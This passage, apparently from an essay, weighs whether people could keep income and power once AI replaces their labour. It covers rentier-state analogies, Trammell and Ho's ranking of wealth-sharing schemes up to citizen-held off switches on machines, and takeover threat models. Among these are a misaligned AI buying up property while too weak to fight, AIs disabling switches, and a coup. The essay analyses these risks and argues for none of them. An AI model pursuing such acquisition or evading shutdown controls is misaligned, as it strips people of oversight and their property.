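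Redistribution might not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues think the state would gain economic leverage over citizens who lived on its payments, because it would no longer depend on them. Duvenaud expects that people whose only income came from the state would become full-time activists, because campaigning for a bigger payment would be their only way to get ahead. Governments would then have a reason to keep them away from power.

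The usual evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living on AI revenue would lose interest in their citizens in the same way, and that they should start taxing AI use before that happens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since most Saudi citizens are well off by world standards. Duvenaud more accurately describes Saudi Arabia as a place where the many relatives of princes have comfortable make-work jobs and little room for politics. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and remains one. The oil states suggest that people a government doesn't need may lose their political voice, or never get one, but they don't show that such people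 usually lose their income. Even these states need human soldiers and officials.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide, such as protest and political conflict. The state laws against AI personhood are a small example of this second kind of feedback, since they stop AIs from accumulating property in their own names before any AI has tried to.

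Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect that companies that profit from replacing people will spend money to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries that hold back will fall behind their rivals. Duvenaud compares the problem to a world war, which people can see coming and still fail to prevent. Jedlička is right that resistance makes the outcome uncertain, but conflict wouldn't necessarily protect owners. If a few families owned most of the machines, angry voters might well target those families.

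### Why payments to people who don't work might last

The economists' argument is more hopeful. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (June 2026), Philip Trammell and Anson Ho point out that every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work has little market value, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. Such payments need not stop once they go to nearly everyone.

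They argue that these payments are stable because taxpayers police each other. Suppose a hundred rich people each owe 10 in tax, and one refuses to pay. The taxes of the other 99 fund the courts and inspectors who make him pay. Each of the 99 could try to save 10 by refusing, but would then be forced to pay too. So they all pay, even if none cares about the pensioners who get the money.

This shows that an arrangement can survive without goodwill or any threat from the people it supports, but not that it will. The same hundred taxpayers could enforce a rule that pays pensioners nothing, which would save each taxpayer 10. They can't switch one at a time, but they could all agree to switch together. If AIs, or a few owners of AIs, made the rules, idle humans would lack the protections that retirees have against such an agreement.

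Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot-owners cooperate with one another only as long as each makes a yearly gift to everyone else. The logic is the same as for taxes. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end this arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

### From a payment to an off switch

Their main contribution is to rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control each gives people over the machines that produce it. Charity gives people no control. With a universal basic income, citizens get cash and can vote for the politicians who tax the companies. A sovereign wealth fund gives the state shares, so the state can vote at company meetings and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves. Under the proposal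 that gives people the most control, each citizen also gets a device that can direct, shut down or even destroy some valuable equipment.

Control doesn't always increase along this scale. A state fund that voted all its shares together might have more influence over a company than millions of small shareholders. An owner's safety depends on who has to keep a promise, and what the owner can do if they break it.

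| Arrangement | Who has to keep a promise | What a citizen can do if they break it |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Donors | Ask again |
| Basic income | The government and taxpayers | Vote, if votes still count |
| State-owned fund | Companies, courts and the government | Vote for a government that will use its shares |
| Citizen-owned shares | Companies and courts | Sue, or vote the shares |
| Shares and an off switch | No one, while the switch works | Turn off the machines |

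Everything above the last row relies on someone else to enforce it. A citizen who owns shares instead of receiving a basic income no longer needs the government to pass on the money, but still needs a court to uphold their ownership. If AIs run the courts, the safety of those shares depends on how loyal the AIs are to the law.

A citizen who can switch off the machines has a way to enforce her claim herself. Suppose AI managers run machines that produce 100 a year and owe her 10 of it. If they stop paying, they keep the 10 but lose all 100 if she turns the machines off. They do better to pay if they think the chance that she will is more than 10 percent. Her threat is fairly believable, because once the payments stop she has little left to lose. Trammell and Ho compare this to a strike, in which workers withhold their labour.

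They admit that the idea might sound cartoonish, and that putting destruction devices on critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if done badly. Economic growth would also weaken the threat. In the earlier example, the machines that existed at the start would make up a tiny part of the economy a century later, so switches on those machines alone would threaten almost none of it. To keep this means of enforcement, people would already need the power to make sure that every new machine had a switch and that no AI had disabled it.

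Trammell and Ho don't assume the state should choose for everyone. People who wanted more control could spend a basic income on voting shares or a family farm. But many might save too little, and one person's control may also protect the neighbours, which is a reason for the state to provide that control. Trammell and Ho urge people to consider the options while these are still politically possible.

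### Is this the same as taking?

If AIs can gradually buy the land and energy they want, people may end up holding very little, as Yudkowsky and Lermen predict. Buying would also avoid most of what makes seizure unattractive, because the AIs wouldn't have to fight or fear punishment, and the sales wouldn't make other owners worry about theft. An AI could do all of this while scrupulously following the law. Duvenaud's argument assumes that researchers have already solved alignment, so it applies even to AIs that obey their users perfectly.

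But this is a different claim from the one that an indifferent AI would rob people because no one could stop it. A landowner who sells to an AI gets paid and may be better off. Evidence that nobles lost their share of a growing economy therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence would gain by seizing what people own. If anything, a falling human share makes seizure less tempting. The argument about states is closer to the original claim, since a government that taxes people out of their homes takes their property without their consent, even if it acts legally.

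The slow, legal ways of losing wealth matter most in a society of AIs, where competition could erode what humans own without any AI intending it. A misaligned AI would have little use for these methods once it dominated the world, but while it was still too weak to fight, it might gladly let people sign away their property.

Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. He thinks people will most likely lose touch with the government and the army gradually, and that someone will then take over quickly, perhaps in a coup, before the slow process is complete. In that case, the lawful losses would matter mainly because they left people unable to resist an unlawful takeover.
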